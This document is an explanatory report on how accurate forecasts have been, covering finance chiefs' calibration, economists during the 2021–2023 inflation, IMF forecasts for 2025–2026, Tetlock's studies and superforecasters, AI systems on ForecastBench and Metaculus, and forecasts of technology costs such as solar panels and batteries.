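The survey produced more than 13,300 forecasts, but they provide less evidence than that many independent forecasts would, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return. In early 2008, all 280 respondents gave ranges that missed the coming crash. Bad luck can't explain the whole result, though, because even in the calmest quarters only 59% of the ranges contained the actual return. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) added surveys from late 2011 to 2017, in which only 24% of the ranges did.

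The central forecasts were much better. Over the full period, the average forecast return and the average actual return were both 5.0%. Moving all the forecasts up or down would therefore have introduced a bias. Tripling the width of the ranges would have brought them roughly into line with the market's past swings.

Boutros and colleagues also tracked individuals who answered repeatedly. After a miss, finance chiefs made their next range almost 15% wider, which added about 2 points to a range of 12.3 points. At that rate, it would take nine misses to reach 40.6 points, the width that returns since 1950 suggest. But they responded less to each further miss, and by the ninth they did not widen their ranges at all. The quarter of finance chiefs with the worst initial calibration widened theirs by only 3% after a miss, compared with 24% for the best quarter. Like the bridge players who kept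 overestimating their results, the finance chiefs received clear feedback and made too little use of it.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

US consumer prices rose by about 9% in the year to June 2022, the fastest increase in four decades. Economists had expected little of this, judging by their interest-rate forecasts. In December 2021, their average forecast for the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year later was 0.5%. The Fed had raised it to between 4.25% and 4.5% by that date to bring inflation down, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Cato Institute.

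Averaging economic forecasts usually makes them more accurate. Glas and Hartmann note that economists' central forecasts in surveys have outperformed successful statistical models, and Breitung and Knüppel call the average forecast very accurate by the field's standards. Averaging helped little here because most forecasters were wrong in the same direction.

Forecasters also failed to notice that inflation had become harder to predict. Liberty Street Economics reports that forecasters' average stated uncertainty about growth doubled when the pandemic began in 2020. Their uncertainty about inflation did not rise dramatically from 2020 to 2022, even though most of them sharply raised their central inflation forecasts.

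### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, January 2025* predicted world growth of 3.3% and inflation of 4.2% for that year. A year later, the IMF estimated that growth had been 3.3% and inflation 4.1%. The forecasts were very accurate, but partly because of luck, as changes in trade policy held growth back while investment in technology, including AI, raised it by a similar amount.

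In April 2025, after the United States announced large tariffs, the IMF cut its growth forecast for the year to 2.8%. Growth was 0.6 points higher than that, according to the IMF's *News in 2025 and World GDP*, so its January forecast was more accurate than the April one, which was made with more information.

Predictions for 2026 have been less accurate. The IMF's inflation forecast for 2026 was 3.5% in January 2025 and 3.8% a year later. Then war in the Middle East disrupted commodity markets. In April 2026 the IMF replaced its usual baseline with a "reference forecast", which assumed that the disruption would fade by the middle of the year. By July its inflation forecast had reached 4.7% (Australian Industry Group, 2026). Tariffs also surprised the IMF, which found that the average US rate was about 5.3 percentage points lower than it had assumed six months earlier.

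### Could anyone have corrected the errors?

Economists have found patterns in past forecast errors, but using them to improve new forecasts is much harder. Earlier research suggested that professional forecasters did not take full account of monetary policy when predicting US growth. Croushore (2025) tried to improve these forecasts using only the data available at the time and found it difficult, even though the forecasts look inefficient in hindsight.

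Patterns in forecasters' errors can also change over time. *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026) describes how Stillwagon allowed for such changes in a standard test of whether professional forecasters' errors are predictable. The test's conclusions reversed. Following the best forecasters doesn't help either, because The Economist found that top performers rarely repeat their success.

The IMF's April 2025 growth forecast was too low. A reader of the recession study might reasonably have concluded that economists are too optimistic and lowered the forecast further, which would have made it less accurate.

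## How accurate are geopolitical forecasts?

Political forecasters have less to learn from than economists do, since a country may have only one coup or peace treaty in an analyst's career. Experts working alone have predicted political events little better than chance. Carefully chosen and trained amateurs have done much better, at least when forecasting a few months ahead, and AI systems now roughly match the best of them.

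### Tetlock's experts

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed highly qualified analysts disagreeing about how the Cold War was going, which made it hard to see what their expertise consisted of. Tetlock's long study required such people to state their predictions as probabilities. According to Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions, each with three probabilities, for a total of more than 80,000 probabilities. To predict economic growth, for example, they divided ten points among growth below 1.75%, growth above 3.25% and anything in between.

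A forecaster can know a good deal and still only tie with the one-in-three rule, often called the "dart-throwing chimp". So the experts' narrow win over it doesn't show that they knew nothing, as people often conclude. Suppose an analyst always gives 80% to one outcome and 10% to each of the other two. If we add up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so that lower is better, the rule always scores 0.667, while the analyst scores 0.06 when the favoured outcome happens and 1.46 when it doesn't. The analyst has to pick the right outcome 57% of the time just to match the rule, when picking at random would be right 33% of the time. An equally knowledgeable analyst who said 57% instead of 80%, and split the rest evenly, would average 0.585 and beat the rule comfortably.

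The question format also made random guessing look better against the experts. Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's point that the questions were hard and the answers covered only plausible outcomes, so experts got no credit for knowing that an economy would not grow by a million per cent. The experts also clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were dreadful. Knowledge therefore helped, but only up to about the level of someone who reads a good newspaper attentively, according to Gardner and Tetlock. Beyond that, they say, a doctorate or a professorship adds almost nothing.

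Simple statistical rules were a fairer test of the experts than random guessing. On average, the experts did slightly worse than a rule that predicted the recent past would continue, and formal statistical models did better than all the experts.

Collins partly defends the experts on the grounds that they were filling in a survey with nothing at stake and probably answered many questions without much thought. In *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (Grossmann and colleagues, 2023), teams of social scientists received past data on subjects such as life satisfaction and political polarisation, and forecast the next 12 months with whatever methods they liked. On average they did no better than simple models, such as one that extends a straight line through the past data. So lack of effort probably doesn't fully explain why the experts in the survey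 did poorly.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock's better experts differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their qualifications, political views or access to secret information. Borrowing labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called the worse forecasters "hedgehogs" and the better ones "foxes". Hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere and often call outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many ideas, qualify their predictions, and change their minds more readily. Hedgehogs did much worse than random guessing. Foxes did slightly better than random guessing, and sometimes slightly better than simply predicting that the recent past would continue.

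Foxes had better calibration and discrimination, and they learned more from surprises. Tetlock calculated how far each expert should have revised their estimate after an unexpected result, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Foxes moved 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. If the evidence justified going from 30% to 70%, a typical fox would have gone to about 54% and a typical hedgehog to about 38%.

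Hedgehogs were much more accurate as a group than individually. The average of their forecasts was about as accurate as the foxes' average. It beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, whereas the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs believed in different big ideas, so their worst errors tended to cancel out.

Foxes were more prone than hedgehogs to assign too much probability to detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then split the possibilities into scenarios involving elections, referendums and economic downturns. The probabilities should still have added up to 100%, but they totaled 158% on average, and 209% among foxes. Detail makes an outcome easier to imagine, and open-minded people seem especially likely to find each scenario plausible. When the experts then scaled their answers back to 100%, the foxes' forecasts were no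 better than the hedgehogs'.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Five university-based groups competed, including the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. The questions had firm deadlines. For example, one from September 2011 was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of the year (it didn't). In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, so the forecasts covered much shorter periods than some that Tetlock had collected earlier, which extended up to 25 years.

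The project recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and randomly assigned them to different ways of working (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Some took a 45-minute course that taught them to check how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Some worked in online teams, where they shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. At the end of the first year, the project put the most accurate 2% in teams together and called them superforecasters.

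The table gives Brier scores from the second year, for questions that were open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original doubled scale, so these are half the published figures.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
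| Teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in its last week, when the outcome was at least three weeks closer. Still, superforecasters' errors were more than three times as large in the first week as in the last, even though all these forecasts were short-term.

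How good the other groups were depends on the baseline. Most of the questions asked whether something would change, and usually it didn't. Satopää and colleagues, who later reanalysed the tournament, used a 21% base rate for change in simulations modelled on its data. Someone who forecast a 21% chance of change every time would score about 0.17. Every group except the superforecasters did worse than that in the first week, and untrained individuals still did worse in the middle weeks. This suggests that much of the skill in political forecasting is remembering how rarely things change, though the comparison is rough because the two analyses used different sets of questions and nobody knew the 21% in advance.

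The forecasters were well calibrated overall, though somewhat overconfident. Their calibration was worst when they gave a probability of 100%. In the first fifth of the time a question was open, forecasters who called an outcome certain were right only about 70% of the time, and many of them then failed to revise the forecast.

Luck does not explain the superforecasters' results. If they had just been lucky, they should have slipped back towards the average the following year, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that they did not in either of two years. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people, also found that skill was surprisingly consistent. In economics, by contrast, the best forecasters rarely repeat their success. Superforecasters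 also worked harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, so the table reflects effort and skilled teammates as well as talent.

None of this helped with some events. One question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone in the last four months of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, which matched the historical frequency, and sensibly lowered it as the weeks went by. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on that question than untrained individuals because they had been more confident that no one would be killed.

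The project's final forecasts combined many people's answers. Its best formula gave more weight to some forecasters and to recent forecasts, then pushed the result away from 50%. The last step makes sense when people know different things. If five people each say 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all five reasons would be more confident than any of them.

### How much of the gain was less noise?

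Satopää and colleagues tested whether the training course, which was meant to correct biases, made forecasters less biased. They used a statistical model that separates bias, noise, and information (how closely forecasts track what happens). They recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and looked mainly at forecasts made 30 days before the outcome was known.

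An improvement in the Brier score is hard to divide among bias, information and noise because their effects interact. For example, reducing noise helps a forecaster more if they are also unbiased. Satopää and colleagues therefore replaced the weaker group's bias, information and noise with the stronger group's, one at a time, and recorded how much the expected score improved at each step. They averaged the results over all six possible orders.

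Noise reduction made the largest contribution in every case, including the course on biases. Among people working alone, the course barely reduced bias, from 0.46 to 0.45 on the model's scale. Bias of that size would, by itself, make someone give a 33% chance to events that happen 19% of the time. The course seems to have made people more consistent instead. According to Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, teamwork reduced noise more than training did and also reduced bias in forecasts made further ahead.

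Superforecasters were less biased than ordinary trained teams, but lower noise accounted for more of their advantage. By the same conversion, the ordinary trained teams' bias would turn a 20% chance of change into 27%, and the superforecasters' bias would turn it into 18%.

These findings are less useful for improving a survey of experts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. A combined forecast from thousands of AI researchers, such as the 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, therefore already has most of this benefit. If it is wrong, that is more likely because the researchers share a bias or because of something none of them could have known, and training each of them to be more consistent would not fix either problem.

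### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete in the same kinds of tournaments. A typical system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, gets forecasts from several language models and combines them. The forecaster Robert de Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question, and estimates that an AI can do a week of human research in half an hour.

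The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from regularly published data, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Earlier in 2026 the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, about a year's worth of AI progress, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would draw level in November. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with one from the company Cassi AI in the lead. This means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, and the margins of error are wide enough that either side could have a modest advantage.

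Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project, disputes this. It sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. Its main complaint, in *Not So Fast*, is that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Because the humans and AI systems answered different questions, the comparison also depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. The institute gives the same warning and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

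Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. In the earlier tournament, shown in the table above, working in a team usually improved the Brier score by about 0.04, more than twice the gap between AI and superforecasters at the start of the year. Working alone probably hurt the 2024 superforecasters less than that, since ForecastBench uses the median of their answers, which already removes some of their individual noise.

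Another objection is that AI systems may be copying the market prices they are shown. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. This undermines the market questions as a test of independent judgement for both AI systems and superforecasters.

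The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the frozen-baseline problem by recruiting people for each tournament. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answer the same questions, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' answers. The table uses Metaculus's scale, on which zero means the two teams were equally accurate and negative scores mean the humans were more accurate.

| Season | AI team's score | Clear human win? |
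|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the AI team tended to win by larger margins, according to Metaculus. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still outperformed every AI system. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that this number had fallen to four by summer. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large leads in earlier Metaculus tournaments to support its case, but these results remove that support. The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best humans on questions of this kind.

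### Have forecasters reached the limit?

If people and machines get the same scores using different methods, both may have reached the limit of how well anyone can predict politics a few months ahead. But AI might also match people only briefly before surpassing them. The AI team's score barely changed between spring and summer 2026, but two seasons are too few to show whether its progress has stopped or only paused.

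Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses the argument that forecasting accuracy has a limit. The argument rests partly on a 2010 study of American football and box office revenue, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6%. But football is a poor guide to politics, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games close. Prediction markets on football improved on a coin flip by about 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professional forecasters improve on one by about 0.13.

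The blogger Scott Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than top humans. Suppose a prediction market full of skilled forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. Alexander's three estimates of the probability that the best possible AI would give it are 54%, 56% and 62%. These estimates rest on loose analogies, including one with chess, so they are little more than educated guesses. All three imply that even the best possible AI would remain unsure about many of the questions that people now find hard.

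Equal scores from AI systems and human forecasters would be stronger evidence of a limit on forecast accuracy if the two groups had worked independently. But AI systems are trained on human writing, and they use the same news as human forecasters and often the same market prices. Both groups may therefore miss the same things, as the 160 teams that tried to predict children's lives did.

These tournaments also cover only questions that can be settled within months, and AI systems that match people on those may not match them on other kinds. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experts at the institute think AI is still behind superforecasters on conditional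 questions. It also notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

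## How accurate are forecasts of technology and its adoption?

Technology forecasts have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Experts have often expected new kinds of machines to arrive sooner than they did, but they have also greatly underestimated how fast the prices of solar panels and batteries would fall. Forecasts about computing have been more accurate than most.

What people are forecasting also matters. A forecast can be about a technology's invention (whether it exists), capability (how well it works), cost (what people pay for it) or adoption (how many people use it). *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) gives the example of flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

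### How many old predictions came true?

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half had arrived in time. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts the figure at about 45%. Eight experts graded each prediction on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average grade was at least "Okay". The best-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

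Kahn and Wiener seem to have been very overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the predictions, though this could mean several things. Muehlhauser thinks they expected that share to come true, because they gave odds equivalent to probabilities of 17% to 83% for a separate list of "less likely" innovations, and must have thought the main list more likely than that.

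A list of this kind can show that forecasters were too optimistic, but not that they were too pessimistic. A technology that arrived in 1975 counted as a success, just like one that arrived in 1999, and technologies that Kahn and Wiener failed to foresee didn't count at all.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. It counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and still count as right. Mullins, a co-author, later applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more and again found that they were as likely to be too early as too late.

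But this comparison leaves out events that have not happened. In Mullins's sample, which also covered subjects such as population and energy, 187 of the 423 forecasts had no actual date to compare with the predicted one. A technology that is 50 years overdue is not counted in the average delay, so forecasters may be too optimistic overall even when these figures balance.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) examined 81 forecasts for 2020 from works published between 1990 and 2000, including a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts. A forecast earned full marks if anyone in the world had tested a finished system, put one on sale or used one experimentally.

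| Forecasts | Counted as right if | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Judges thought it a good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
| About 300 technology forecasts (Fye and colleagues) | It happened within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| 128 technology forecasts, ten or more years ahead (Mullins) | It happened within 30% of the horizon, or within the stated range | 37% |
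| 81 military forecasts | A working system existed by 2020 | 76% (average mark) |

The military forecasters had an easier test than the others, so they were not necessarily better. A system only had to exist by 2020, however early it arrived, and partly correct forecasts earned partial marks. Their score rose from 76% to 81% when Kott and Perconti counted every forecast that was at least half right, and to 89% when they counted every forecast that had pointed to a promising area of research. But Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "this may be possible" into "this will be available", so the forecasters may deserve a score higher than 76%.

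Mullins estimated that random guessing would succeed 21% of the time under the 30% rule. Across all subjects, forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 49% of the time, and forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time. Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing, but the test could only detect methods that were clearly worse than guessing, so it can't support that conclusion for expert opinion. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so they are a poor guide to experts in general.

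Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that specialists were no better than other people at making predictions in their own field. Tetlock later found the same for politics.

Fye and colleagues found better results for experts. In their data, the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen. Mullins's later data don't confirm the finding about experts. Only 19 of 58 events in the expert forecasts had happened, compared with 52 of 78 in the trend forecasts.

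### Why computing did better

About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computers and communication came true, but less than about half did in every other field. Albright thinks this is because computers had already been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with average marks of 0.87 for information technologies such as sensors and cyber warfare, and 0.65 for physical ones such as weapons, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why.

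Forecasts that underestimated progress were often about computing. In a National Defense University review, senior Army scientists graded 104 topics from a 1992 technology forecast. They thought very few forecasts had underestimated progress, but those few included computer memory and distributed processing. The economist John Kay makes a similar point in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He argues that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far more progress than happened in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

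AI progress depends heavily on computing, so AI forecasts based on measured trends may be more reliable than the overall success rates suggest. This applies less to forecasts of when AI will reach human level, because that threshold is uncertain.

### Solar panels and batteries

Forecasts of clean energy prices are the clearest case of excessive pessimism. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, an annual fall of 2.6% cuts the cost by 23%, 6% cuts it by 46%, and 15% cuts it by 80%.

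These thousands of mistakes came from only nine teams whose models had similar limits built in, so they are not independent. Many models of this kind set a minimum price for solar power and a maximum speed at which countries could build it. Actual prices repeatedly fell below the minimums. The limits also reinforced each other, since cheaper panels encourage construction and more construction makes panels cheaper. Modellers call their results "projections" to signal that they are not forecasts, but governments still use them to plan.

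A simple rule did better. Wright's law holds that each doubling of total production cuts the cost by a fixed percentage:

Cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ

For battery packs, r is about 28%, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*. Production has grown by about 60% a year, doubling roughly every 18 months, which implies that prices fall by about 20% a year. The Woodwell Climate Research Center (2026) reports the same rate of decline for the past decade. Experts expected a much slower decline. A collection of 1,100 forecasts pointed to a price of about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024.

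In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies, using earlier data to predict past costs. Wright's law was the most accurate. Later researchers added error ranges to the rule. Way and colleagues report that these ranges matched the actual errors in about 6,000 test forecasts for 50 technologies, made up to 20 years ahead.

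To use Wright's law, forecasters must know how much the industry will produce. Way and colleagues tested it on solar, wind and batteries using the actual production figures for later years, which no forecaster could have had. Still, a forecast published in 2010 using a basic version of the law predicted the 2020 cost of solar power far better than the official projections of the time.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) compared experts with rules of this kind by checking forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later. The rules were more accurate, and their ranges contained the actual cost much more often. But both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.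 Wider ranges from the experts would therefore have contained more of the actual costs, but their central estimates would still have been too high.

Meng and colleagues suspect that government policies and market changes sped up progress across the whole energy sector. If so, the surprisingly fast progress in the six technologies had a shared cause, and should be counted as closer to one surprise than to six. Experts may also have avoided predicting large changes for fear of looking foolish. Gambhir, a researcher, told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, as happened with solar power systems.

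Forecasters have only partly corrected the error. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues) reviewed 40 studies published since 2020 and found that most of the costs projected for 2050 were close to current costs. For large American solar plants, the projected investment cost for 2050 was 30% above the current one.

Solar power is a poor guide to technology in general. Way and colleagues point out that most technologies do not get steadily cheaper. Fossil fuels cost about as much as they did 140 years ago after adjusting for inflation, carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Energy models have repeatedly overestimated nuclear power and carbon capture, according to climatechange.ie's *Wind and solar power are on track to exceed expectations again*. Raising forecasts for nuclear power because experts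 had been too pessimistic about solar would have made them less accurate. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament also overestimated progress in climate technology.

### Technologies that came late

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. It took until 2022 for an American laboratory to get more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the target containing the fuel, and fusion still does not supply electricity to the public. Kahn and Wiener expected that in the 1980s and 1990s countries would build many fast-breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, but countries built only a few.

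Self-driving cars also arrived later than predicted. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, at first only in part of the Phoenix area. These examples are famous because they were late, so they don't show how common such delays are.

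Factories make solar panels by the million, which gives manufacturers many chances to improve them, while a fusion plant is a huge, complicated project that engineers can't repeat often. Experts may be better at judging such differences than at predicting a future price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted for each customer. Researchers then estimate future costs from the record of similar technologies. In tests on solar and wind power, the estimated ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

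### From working machines to common use

Even when a technology works, people may take a long time to adopt it, partly because they keep using the equipment they already have. If a country replaces one car in 15 each year and every new car from tomorrow is electric, about half the cars on the road will still burn fuel seven years later. New technology may also need new laws, trained workers and supporting equipment such as charging points.

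Sometimes people don't want a new technology. Kay noted in 1998 that automated grocery shops were technically feasible but that shoppers had no interest in them. Armies often wait for a war before they buy new weapons in quantity, so Kott and Perconti graded forecasts on whether a system worked rather than on how many armies had it. Wise found that people were worse at predicting the effects of new technology than at predicting the technology itself.

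Adoption forecasts can also be too low. The International Energy Agency has repeatedly underestimated how much solar power countries would install over the past 15 years, according to the Woodwell Climate Research Center. In Way and colleagues' figures, the energy produced by solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year over three decades, doubling about every two years. One explanation for errors like this, from Boston University's *Signs of Hope?*, is that official baseline projections assume governments will keep their existing policies, but many governments went on to increase their support for renewable energy.

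Solar power spread faster than the agency expected, but more slowly than we might expect given its price. Quartz reports that politics and opposition from established companies held back renewable energy even as its costs fell faster than experts had forecast.

The forecasting project TechCast predicts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. According to Kott and Perconti, it reports average errors of three years in one direction and one year in the other for forecasts ten years ahead. That is much better than most of the results above, but the project seems to have relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%.

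AI timelines are mostly about capability and cost. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but employers could take years to adopt such machines. Widespread replacement of workers is therefore likely to come later than the survey's estimate. There is less reason to add a delay when considering the dangers a single powerful system could pose.

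### Do futurists have a good record?

In 2022 the research company Arb scored old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It did the work for Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who thought the writers' record was tolerable overall. Karnofsky found this mildly encouraging for modern AI forecasts, since the novelists wrote largely to entertain, while Open Philanthropy's staff had spent thousands of hours on their reports. Effort may help less than this suggests, because people who write official-looking reports can care more about seeming respectable than about being right.

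The programmer Dan Luu thinks futurists have a bad record. Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were specific enough and old enough to check. Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Many of the others made predictions too vague to score.

These are different people from Arb's three novelists, so both assessments could be right. But how the predictions are graded matters at least as much as whose predictions are chosen. Kurzweil has claimed to be right 86% of the time, and Luu's 7% comes from the same list of predictions. Kurzweil counted 115 of the 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were a year or two out. Without those 12, his figure would still be 78%, so most of the disagreement is about whether the predictions came true at all.

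Suppose someone predicted that by 2010 most people would dictate their letters to a computer. A lenient grader might call the prediction correct because dictation software was on sale by then, but that would treat a forecast of adoption as a forecast of capability. A strict grader would call it wrong because most people were still typing.

Caution also raises a forecaster's success rate. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, mostly for betting against other people's bold claims. This means that Caplan can recognise an unlikely claim, not that he can foresee new technology. Conversely, a 10% success rate on very surprising predictions could be good for someone who gave each of them a 5% chance, though it is terrible for someone who presented them as near certainties.

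Luu's main complaint about Kurzweil is that he exaggerated the trends, so his record may not count against extending trends, the method that did best in Mullins's study. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. By Luu's figures, the rise at the time was 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it was not speeding up.

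## Does accuracy on short forecasts carry over to long ones?

AI timelines often extend decades ahead, while most tournament questions close within a year. Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill can extend to the longer range. In the best study available, specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than other forecasters even when predicting 25 years ahead. But the study was small, and specialists in border disputes had no advantage at any time range. Most other long-range forecasts are too vague to score or hard to compare fairly with short ones.

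### Why old forecasts teach so little

One way to test long-range forecasting is to find old forecasts and score them. Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and found it difficult to learn much from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use at some point between 1972 and 1988. The Brier score requires an outcome of 1 or 0, and nobody can assign one without knowing how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as "reliable".

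Other forecasts were precise, but the data needed to check them were missing. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. When the true figure is this uncertain, graders can't tell whether a forecast was right or slightly off. The problem is worse for long forecasts, because governments may stop measuring something before the forecast's target date.

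Few forecasters stated probabilities, so their calibration is hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident, but badly overconfident if they were 90% confident. Words such as "likely" don't show how confident they were, because people use them for very different probabilities.

Most exercises also lacked a baseline, so high accuracy could simply mean that the questions were easy. Anyone can get a perfect record by predicting that the world's population will still be above 5 billion in ten years. Mullins did compare old forecasts with random guessing, but Muehlhauser, who commissioned that study, finds the comparison unconvincing.

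Nobody connected with even the best-known long-range forecasting exercises seems to have gone back to check the forecasts, so the forecasters may have had little reason to try hard. We mostly don't know how accurate long-range forecasts are, but these problems aren't evidence that they are inaccurate.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock's long study of experts included a few forecasts that avoid most of these problems. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them after they came due in 2022. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions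 would break away.

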